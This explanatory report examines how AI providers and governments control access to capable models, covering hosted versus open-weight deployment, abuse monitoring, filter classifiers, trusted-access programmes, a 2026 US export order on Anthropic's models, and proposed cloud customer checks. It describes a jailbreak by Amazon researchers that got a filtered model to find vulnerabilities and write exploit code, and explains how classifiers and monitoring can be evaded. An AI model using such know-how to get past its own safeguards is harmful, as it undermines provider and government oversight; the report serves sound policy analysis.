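# API gatekeeping and cloud customer checks when capable AI runs on local hardware

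## Where can a capable AI model run, and who can control it there?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write, translate, answer questions, analyse images and produce software. Much of the effort to prevent dangerous uses of these models relies on controlling access. AI companies check who holds an account and watch for abuse, and governments have proposed that firms renting out computing power should identify their customers. Both measures work only when the user reaches the model through another company's machines, so they don't cover someone who runs a model on their own hardware.

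A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and consists mostly of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between units. During training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The most computationally intensive stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Once training is finished, anyone who has the weights can store and copy them like any other large file.

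Using a trained model is called inference. The model takes in a request as tokens, units of text about the length of a short word or part of one, and computes its answer one token at a time. A single answer needs a tiny fraction of the computing power ("compute") that training took, although newer "reasoning" systems use more compute per answer because they generate intermediate steps before answering.

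Developers decide how much of this to release. Some models are used only inside the company. The public can use others through an app or an API, the interface by which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, or further training on the customer's own examples. In all these cases the weights stay with the provider, and the model is called hosted, or "closed". Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models open source, although their developers usually withhold the training data and code, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

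### One request in four places

A network engineer might paste a piece of company software into an AI model and ask it to look for security holes. This is a routine request, but an intruder might make the same one.

If the engineer uses a hosted model, the code travels to the provider's servers. The provider knows the account and payment details, and its software can inspect the request and the answer. OpenAI states in its API data guide that it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Customers need OpenAI's approval to have their content left out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, notes that a host can also limit how fast a customer sends requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

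These powers can extend to resellers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers many companies' models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review what its classifiers flag. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud firm, also requires customers to accept 30-day retention to use the Fable 5 models.

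A provider can, at least by design, monitor how its model is used without its staff reading customers' content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a system in which software looks for patterns of misuse across related requests, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or is encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

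Now suppose the engineer picks an open-weight model and sends the same code to a company that runs such models for a fee. Like the provider of a hosted model, that company knows the account, processes the text, and can refuse the request, but its policy and the developer's role are different. Fireworks, one such company, keeps prompts and answers to open models only in temporary memory unless the customer opts in to logging, according to its *Zero Data Retention*. It does log metadata, such as token counts, and one of its interfaces stores conversations for 30 days unless the customer switches that off. On Bedrock, AWS retains flagged traffic for OpenAI's hosted models for up to 30 days, but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule. AWS can still suspend any customer who breaks its terms, but its *Data retention* also describes a mode in which it writes no request to durable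 storage and shares none with the model's developer.

In the third setting, the engineer's firm rents machines from a cloud company, copies the weights onto them and runs the model itself. The cloud company knows who pays but does not process individual requests to the model. AWS states that the system underneath its rented machines gives no operator a way to read their memory, and its *Data protection in Amazon EC2* makes customers responsible for controlling their own content. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers have billing information and basic data on hardware use. From these, providers could probably tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference and how much compute it uses, but they could not learn finer details without access to the customer's code and data. A cloud company can therefore close an account but cannot refuse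 individual requests to the model.

Finally, the engineer's firm can run the model on a workstation or on a private cluster, a group of linked servers that it owns. Once downloaded, the model needs no internet connection. The firm can log how its staff use the model and forbid any use it chooses. Nobody controls an individual with a laptop in this way, and the only trace outside the building may be the download.

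| Setting | Who can see the request | Who knows the user's identity | Who can refuse or log a request | Who can ban the user | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider or a reseller; in some arrangements only their software | The provider or reseller, from the account | The provider or reseller | The provider or reseller | The provider, for everyone |
| Open-weight model served by another company | The serving company | The serving company, from the account | The serving company | The serving company, on its own service only | The serving company, on its own service only |
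| Open-weight model on rented cloud machines | The customer; by design, not the cloud company | The cloud company knows who rents; the customer knows its own users | The customer | The cloud company, by closing the whole account | Nobody |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | The owner of the hardware | The owner | The owner | The owner, among its own users | Nobody |

The first row of the table simplifies who knows the user. An engineer may reach a hosted model through an app that another firm built on the API, and the provider may then know only that firm, so an account may not identify the person using the model.

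### Why open weights cannot come back

The last column follows from the fact that model weights are files, which people can copy. A developer can stop distributing its weights, and the sites that host downloads can delete them. Bengio and colleagues regard such deletion as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but it does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot ensure that flaws in those copies are fixed, because their holders do not have to install updates. The copies are hard to trace as well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution across several countries. Releasing a model's weights is therefore irreversible, while a developer that keeps them private can still release them later.

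Closed weights could end up in the same condition if they were stolen or leaked. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Users have good reasons to want weights that nobody can take back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several. Organisations can host the model privately, so that no data returns to its developer, adapt it to their own task, and pay only for the compute. A provider also cannot change or retire their copy, which matters to anyone who has built a product on a particular version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds other uses: work in places without a reliable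 connection, fine-tuning for languages that commercial developers neglect, safety research that needs the weights themselves, and responding to attacks, when security teams may want to run a model on their own infrastructure. The engineer in the example might be on such a team.

Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, cite Bengio and colleagues for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of release. Bengio and colleagues said so only of models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and even then made it depend on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Neither document settles whether the benefits outweigh the risk for the models that access controls exist to contain.

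### The assumption behind access control

Open weights have existed for years without making access control pointless. The reason is a belief about hardware, which Heim and colleagues set out in their case for using cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries. It breaks down into three claims that evidence can test:

1. Dangerous capability needs a large model.
2. Large models need data centres.
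3. Few firms run those data centres.

If all three hold, publishing a dangerous model's weights matters less than it seems to, because most people who download them must still run them through one of a few companies.

The claim about size had strong support when regulators first took it up. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) described models that gained "ever higher capabilities through ever larger training runs". Bengio and colleagues report that more of the improvement has since come from refinement after the initial training and from extra compute during use. Smaller models have also gained capabilities that once required larger ones. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six standard tests and tracked over time the smallest size needed to pass a given average score. For an average of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a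 year.

That is good evidence of a trend but weaker evidence of danger. Puri concedes that developers may tune models to the tests, and the best model in the collection averaged only 52%. The result also concerns a fixed score, so it is compatible with the newest capabilities appearing first in the largest models, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected in 2024. CNAS forecast that rising costs would leave a few firms at the frontier, while the cost of training a model to any given level would fall roughly a thousandfold in five years. So the claim about size tends to be true of this year's most advanced capability and to become false of the same capability later.

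How much this matters depends on the harm. A scam has to fool a person, and people do not become much harder to fool each year, so a fixed level of skill may remain enough indefinitely. Puri estimated the computing needs of disinformation, voice-cloning, phishing and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would meet the upper estimate for each campaign. This assumes that models with under 30 billion weights can do the work, and Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved this. By contrast, the skill needed to break into software may keep rising, because defenders repair holes as their own tools improve.

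The claim about data centres is strongest for training. For use, it doesn't distinguish between serving many users and running one copy. Heim and colleagues wrote of compute to "train and deploy at large scales", and a company with millions of users does need a data centre, but the engineer needs only enough hardware for one copy. For the largest open-weight models, that is still a lot. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues judged that serving and fine-tuning them took substantial compute and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This becomes less reassuring as smaller models catch up.

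How many firms control AI hardware depends on whether one counts the users of data centres or their owners. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI's share at perhaps 10% to 15%. It lists smaller language-model companies and the running of open-weight models among the likely uses of the rest. Account checks at the leading developers therefore leave much of the world's AI hardware uncovered, even if, as Epoch AI expects, OpenAI and Anthropic take a growing share. Ownership is more concentrated, with Google and Meta holding about a third of the total, so a rule aimed at hardware owners could reach much that a rule aimed at model developers would miss.

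The three claims are separate, so a control can fail because one of them is false while the other two hold. For example, a developer might train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique known as distillation, and the small model might pick up a dangerous skill. Every large model may still run in a handful of data centres, but someone can misuse the small one without renting a machine, so no cloud provider gets the chance to check them. Or a criminal group or hostile state might buy its own cluster. The model still needs as much hardware as before, but the control fails because the group or state owns that hardware.

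Access control can also fail even if all three claims are true. Suppose an actual intruder sends the engineer's request to a very large open-weight model on a well-known company's servers. The developer's account checks do not apply, because the developer is not involved. The proposal by Heim and colleagues does not apply either, because its definition of a compute provider covers firms that rent out raw computing power but not companies that sell access to ready-made models. The company serving the model could stop the request, but in this case neither control requires it to check.

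## How do AI companies control who uses a hosted model?

The provider of a hosted model can restrict what people do with it because every request passes through servers that the provider or its partners run. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name. The developer lets people use a system without giving them copies. It has to limit what users can do and stop them from undoing those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Shevlane judged cloud services better suited to this than software on users' own hardware.

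In 2021, OpenAI set requirements for applications case by case and refused some kinds outright, including tweet generators, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026). In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it also stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. From then on almost anyone could start using the models, and OpenAI relied on catching abuse as it happened. In 2026 advance approval returned for the riskiest capabilities, in addition to the everyday checks.

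### Rules, accounts and identity

AI companies' everyday checks start with written rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use its apps, developers on its API, customers of cloud resellers, and users of other firms' products built on Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid weapons development, fraud, malicious hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Both also restrict training other models on their outputs. OpenAI says it does this because such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

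A rule by itself stops only people willing to obey it, but it gives the company grounds for refusing service to those who break it. Anthropic, for example, forbids users to look for vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's permission, but allows this on systems they own. An engineer checking company software for security holes and an intruder checking a stolen copy may send identical requests, but only the engineer is following the rule.

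Sign-up and payment tie an account to a contact address and usually to a card or a company. Anthropic forbids stolen payment methods and automated account creation, and a provider can look for signs of both. These checks identify the payer, who may not be the user, particularly when people reach the model through another firm's app. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required its approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. It exempts ordinary applications that use a model to power a feature, so only the application's maker knows who those users are.

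Both companies also ask some users to prove who they are. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for a legal name, address and registration number as well (*Identity verification on Claude*). OpenAI may also check tax and business records, and it lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to come back under another (*API Organization Verification*). Anthropic prompts users for verification when they reach certain capabilities or during routine checks, while OpenAI lets applicants who fail keep the access they already had. Identity checks reveal little about a user's purpose, since a criminal with a valid passport can pass them.

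Regional blocks restrict access by location. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services, or supply them to others, outside its supported regions, and OpenAI accepts identity documents only from countries it supports. These blocks can exclude a country, but they don't distinguish people by nationality within a permitted one. Determined people can get around any of these entry checks, for instance by using someone else's account.

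### Filters, monitoring and bans

Once a user has access, the provider can inspect their requests. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for something potentially harmful or when the model starts to produce it, and then block the response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company sets them for cybersecurity. Anthropic blocks plainly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as the engineer's request to find security holes. It also blocks a band of requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model for general use when it came out in June 2026, had the widest margin the company had ever set. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead.

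The margin exists because filters can fail. A "jailbreak" is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and when the margin is wide, a small jailbreak unlocks only the harmless requests within it. Anthropic worries most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. At the end of June it knew of none for Fable 5, but it expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. The margin also blocks some legitimate requests. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that ordinary biology questions trigger many false alarms, which it accepted because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

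Filters that check one exchange at a time can miss misuse that shows only over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan users' content and behaviour. These include classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Trained staff then review flagged accounts, looking at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time. Because this kind of monitoring needs stored data, Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5, though it admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the policy has real drawbacks with customers. The security website Botcrawl reported that OpenAI may limit its more permissive cyber models for customers who don't let it keep their data or who come through other companies' platforms, because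 it knows less about who they are and what they intend.

OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists a warning or a blocked answer as the usual penalty, with bans for egregious behaviour. When OpenAI bans someone for planning violence, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. A ban ends the person's access to one company's models, but they can still try a competitor or download an open-weight model.

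Anthropic and OpenAI also report some users to the authorities. Both report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI sends its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

### What the companies have caught

The main public evidence that these layers work comes from companies' threat reports, which describe misuse they have found. Anthropic published its first in April 2025. That August it described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. In November 2025 it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, closed accounts over the following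 ten days, and informed victims and authorities. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, most of which used AI to speed up familiar methods.

These cases are good evidence that monitoring catches serious misuse by capable people, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm, because in both of Anthropic's cases the attackers had already reached some of their targets. The companies could then use what they saw to improve detection, which nobody can do for an attack run on the attacker's own hardware.

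Nobody can work out a detection rate from these reports, because they contain only the misuse the companies noticed and chose to publish. If next year's report lists twice as many cases, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or greater openness. A company could learn more if it had testers attempt misuse without telling the monitoring team, then counted how often the team caught them. Anthropic had outsiders attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, but that tested the filters more than the monitoring behind them.

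Companies usually learn that their checks missed someone only when information arrives from outside. In February 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister about the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the perpetrator's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers banned the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. After the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed. By then OpenAI had loosened its criteria for going to the police, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the first account if it were discovered today.

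In this case, OpenAI detected, reviewed and banned the account as it intended. The failures were in its decision not to tell the police and its later attempt to keep the person out. With a lower threshold for referral, OpenAI would have reported this account to the police, but presumably also the accounts of many people who did not intend to hurt anyone. Objections to that kind of surveillance are part of the case for running AI locally.

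### Trusted access

None of these layers handles the engineer's request well, because a filter strict enough to stop an intruder also stops the engineer. Companies have responded by vetting some users in advance and relaxing the filters for them, an arrangement known as trusted access. Anthropic lets security professionals apply to its Cyber Verification Program and runs a similar program for the life sciences.

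For its strongest models in cybersecurity, Anthropic goes further and chooses which organisations may use them. Project Glasswing, its programme for securing widely used software, began in early April 2026 by giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more members. Anthropic has also limited later Mythos models to vetted organisations.

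OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, has several levels. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* reports that verified defenders get fuller use of GPT-5.5 for defensive work, but requests that could contribute to real harm remain restricted. On 7 May, OpenAI began a limited preview of a still more permissive variant (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). According to Botcrawl, individuals can verify their identity online, businesses can apply through their OpenAI representative, and users who complete further authentication can request higher levels.

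Vetting gives a company some evidence, beyond the text of a request, about who is asking and why. But it is slow and favours organisations the company already knows. A small hospital's only network engineer may need access more than a bank's security department does, and be less likely to get it. Members of approved organisations can still misuse their access, or someone can steal their logins.

### The order of 12 June 2026

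On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, with strong filters, went to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, write code demonstrating how to exploit it. Their report reached the US government.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricting exports of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In US export law, a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States.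 The order therefore covered foreigners living in the country, including those who worked for Anthropic, and it took effect immediately. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A regional block would have excluded users abroad but not a Canadian in Texas. Payment details identify the payer, who may not be the user. Checking every user's identity would still have left gaps, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually do not establish citizenship. Nationality was even harder to check through the API. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that businesses had built the models into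 internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee might use Fable 5 without ever logging in to it.

Anthropic complied but objected. In its statement that evening, it called the jailbreak narrow and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in statute. According to the administration, Amazon had raised its concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

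Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order took away. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that matched Fable 5 in these tests. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier models in that series. Lutnick could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 within hours, but he could not do the same with a model that people had already downloaded.

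### The terms of return

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the list covered around 100 organisations. Axios, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

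Lutnick's stated condition was brief. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Engadget, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address the models' security risks proactively. Anthropic gave a longer account of what it had done and promised:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more innocent requests during routine coding.
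- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publication.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

The 99% figure measures how well the classifier blocks one known technique, and is weak evidence of how well it would block techniques that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. No such scale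 existed in June, so the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge whether Amazon's finding was serious.

Anthropic's list contains no nationality check, but the company changed its identity rules at about the same time. This led Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) to suggest that it was preparing to bring the models back. Anthropic's spokesperson denied any connection, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026), and said the checks were a way for a "small subset" of users whose accounts the company had flagged to appeal. The new rules took effect on 8 July and, as Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) states, apply only to consumer accounts. A second order like the first would therefore probably force Anthropic to shut out its business customers again.

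The government continued to play a part in choosing users after the order. At about the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, noted that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default. Unlike that list, Trusted Access for Cyber is open to applications from defenders.

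### Is remote access an export?

Lutnick's letter rested on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

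The larger question is whether someone who sends a request to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under US rules, "releasing" technology to a foreigner in the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 is probably not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has written that potential access to a technology does not reveal it. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also treated remote use of cloud software as not an export in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

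The case for the government starts from the purpose of export controls. Loveless (2026) notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that these controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The government could also argue that access gives away part of the technology, because a foreign laboratory could use Fable 5's answers to train its own model by distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the rules on release to foreigners inside the US exclude that version. Another theory treats each answer as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. That theory would fit a model that writes exploits, but Lutnick's letter named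 the models and not their answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, without conceding the point. The uncertainty matters for any rule controlling foreign use of hosted models. The law is clearer about weights, since giving them to a foreigner is probably a release. But the regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, and that exemption seems to fit openly published weights much better than it fits Fable 5, which no customer could copy.

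## What would cloud know-your-customer rules require, and whom would they miss?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer knows who uses them. But if users have to rent machines to run the model, a cloud company at least knows who pays. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require cloud companies to establish who their customers are, as anti-money-laundering laws already require of banks.

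In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) schemes from companies that supply computing power for advanced AI development, as Ansari (2026) recounts in *Beyond Training*. The logic comes from finance. A government cannot watch every money launderer, but most launderers need a bank, so it puts duties on the banks. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, develops the argument. It would have cloud companies secure the models and equipment in their care, keep records that regulators can consult, verify what customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules.

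Cloud companies already have billing records and can close accounts, but they normally cannot see what a customer's software does. Zhu (2026) points out in *Internet Architecture*, a report for the US Congress, that specific malicious uses are difficult to monitor when customers encrypt their data on the server. Internet providers could instead cut the connections to a whole country, but that would block everyone there. A workable rule therefore has to rest mainly on who the customer is and how much computing power they use.

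### The US proposal of January 2024

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind on 29 January 2024. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) describes the two executive orders behind it. Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, directed the department to propose KYC requirements because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, added a requirement to keep records on foreign customers who train certain large models.

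Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), each American provider of rented computing infrastructure would need a written "customer identification program". The provider would first find out whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, it would have no further duties for that account. A beneficial owner is anyone who substantially controls the customer or holds at least 25% of it.

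If the network engineer from the earlier example worked for a Portuguese firm that wanted to run an open-weight model on rented American machines, the cloud company would collect the firm's details before opening an account. These would include its name, address, owners, payment details, email address, telephone number and the places where it would use the service. The company would also record the IP addresses the firm connected from. It would verify the firm's identity through documents or other means, and would need rules for when to refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not verify the customer. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

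An intruder with a genuine Portuguese company would pass the same checks. The proposal's stated aims included making it easier for law enforcement to request customer records, and those records would probably help more after a crime than before it. The checks would also make it harder for people a government had already identified as dangerous to rent cloud computing under their own names.

A provider would also have 15 days to notify the department after learning that a foreign customer's deal could result in the training of a large AI model that might aid malicious cyber activity. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates of the training, and the customer's measures for protecting the model's weights. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later notices, so the proposal set no computing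 threshold for reporting.

Customers often buy cloud services through resellers, and could easily avoid the checks that way if the rules covered only direct sales. American providers would have to make their foreign resellers run the same identification program, and certify each reseller's program to the department themselves every year. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

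The Commerce Secretary could also bar or restrict accounts linked to a foreign person or country involved in malicious use of American cloud services. Providers would have 180 days after the decision to comply, long enough for hackers to open accounts under other names. Providers that broke the rules would face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

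Providers with an approved programme for detecting abuse could get an exemption from the identity checks but not from the training reports. The department was therefore willing to accept good detection instead of identity checks, at least for ordinary hacking.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The department does not appear to have finished the rule. Its consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists no later step in its entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks come from the 2021 order, so they do not depend on the revoked one.

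Members of Congress have tried to revive the idea. A draft bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer, prepared on 11 January (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Companies would have to notify the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency of any customer with links to certain foreign entities, a category borrowed from the tax code. The draft's title refers only to training AI models, but this duty would apply to any use of the service. The draft has no bill number, and it would have been largely redundant if the 2024 proposal had taken effect.

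In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's committee on China, introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. Current law generally forbids cloud companies to disclose customers' content or records to the government, according to a release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). The bill would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Moolenaar said in the release that the bill would require companies to verify their users' identities, but the official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) mentions only notifications to the government. The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 30 June.

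The Remote Access Security Act has gone further, passing the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would bring remote access to controlled items under the main export-control statute, giving BIS clear power to regulate chip rentals. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that companies would need to verify customers to comply. The latest step listed in PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, is the bill's referral to the Senate Banking Committee.

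Some American licences for exporting chips now require customer checks. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January sets conditions for licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, including that the final recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This leaves the checking to the buyer in China, where American officials would have difficulty inspecting it.

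In mid-November, BIS issued a broader rule, effective 19 November. BIS (2026) said it would stop people from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

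The November rule mostly avoids the question of whether remote access is an export by attaching the licence to the chips. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, far more than a customer needs to run one copy of a model.

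A seller or data-centre operator can hardly comply with the rule without asking who its customers' parent companies are, though the rule does not prescribe identity documents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS also extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Qualifying American-headquartered buyers are exempt. In May, before the rule came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, judged that the success of controls on cloud access would depend on their scope, their enforcement and how the government defined a cloud service as an export.

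### Who falls outside

The 2024 proposal would not have covered many of the people who could misuse an open-weight model, even if it had become law in full.

| Person or organisation | Identity check? | Report to the government? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firm with American owners, renting machines from an American provider | Only to confirm that they are US persons | No | The duties stop once the provider has established that they are US persons |
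| Foreign firm training a large model on American machines | Yes | Yes, if the model meets the technical conditions | The rule's central case |
| Foreign firm running or lightly adapting an open-weight model on American machines | Yes | Not for running it; probably not for light adaptation | Reports cover only the training of large models |
| Customer of a foreign cloud company abroad | Only if that company resells an American service | Only if that company resells an American service | The rule binds American providers and, through them, their resellers |
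| Customer of a company that serves ready-made open-weight models | Probably not | No | The customer does not rent infrastructure |
| Owner of a private cluster | No | No | The owner rents nothing |

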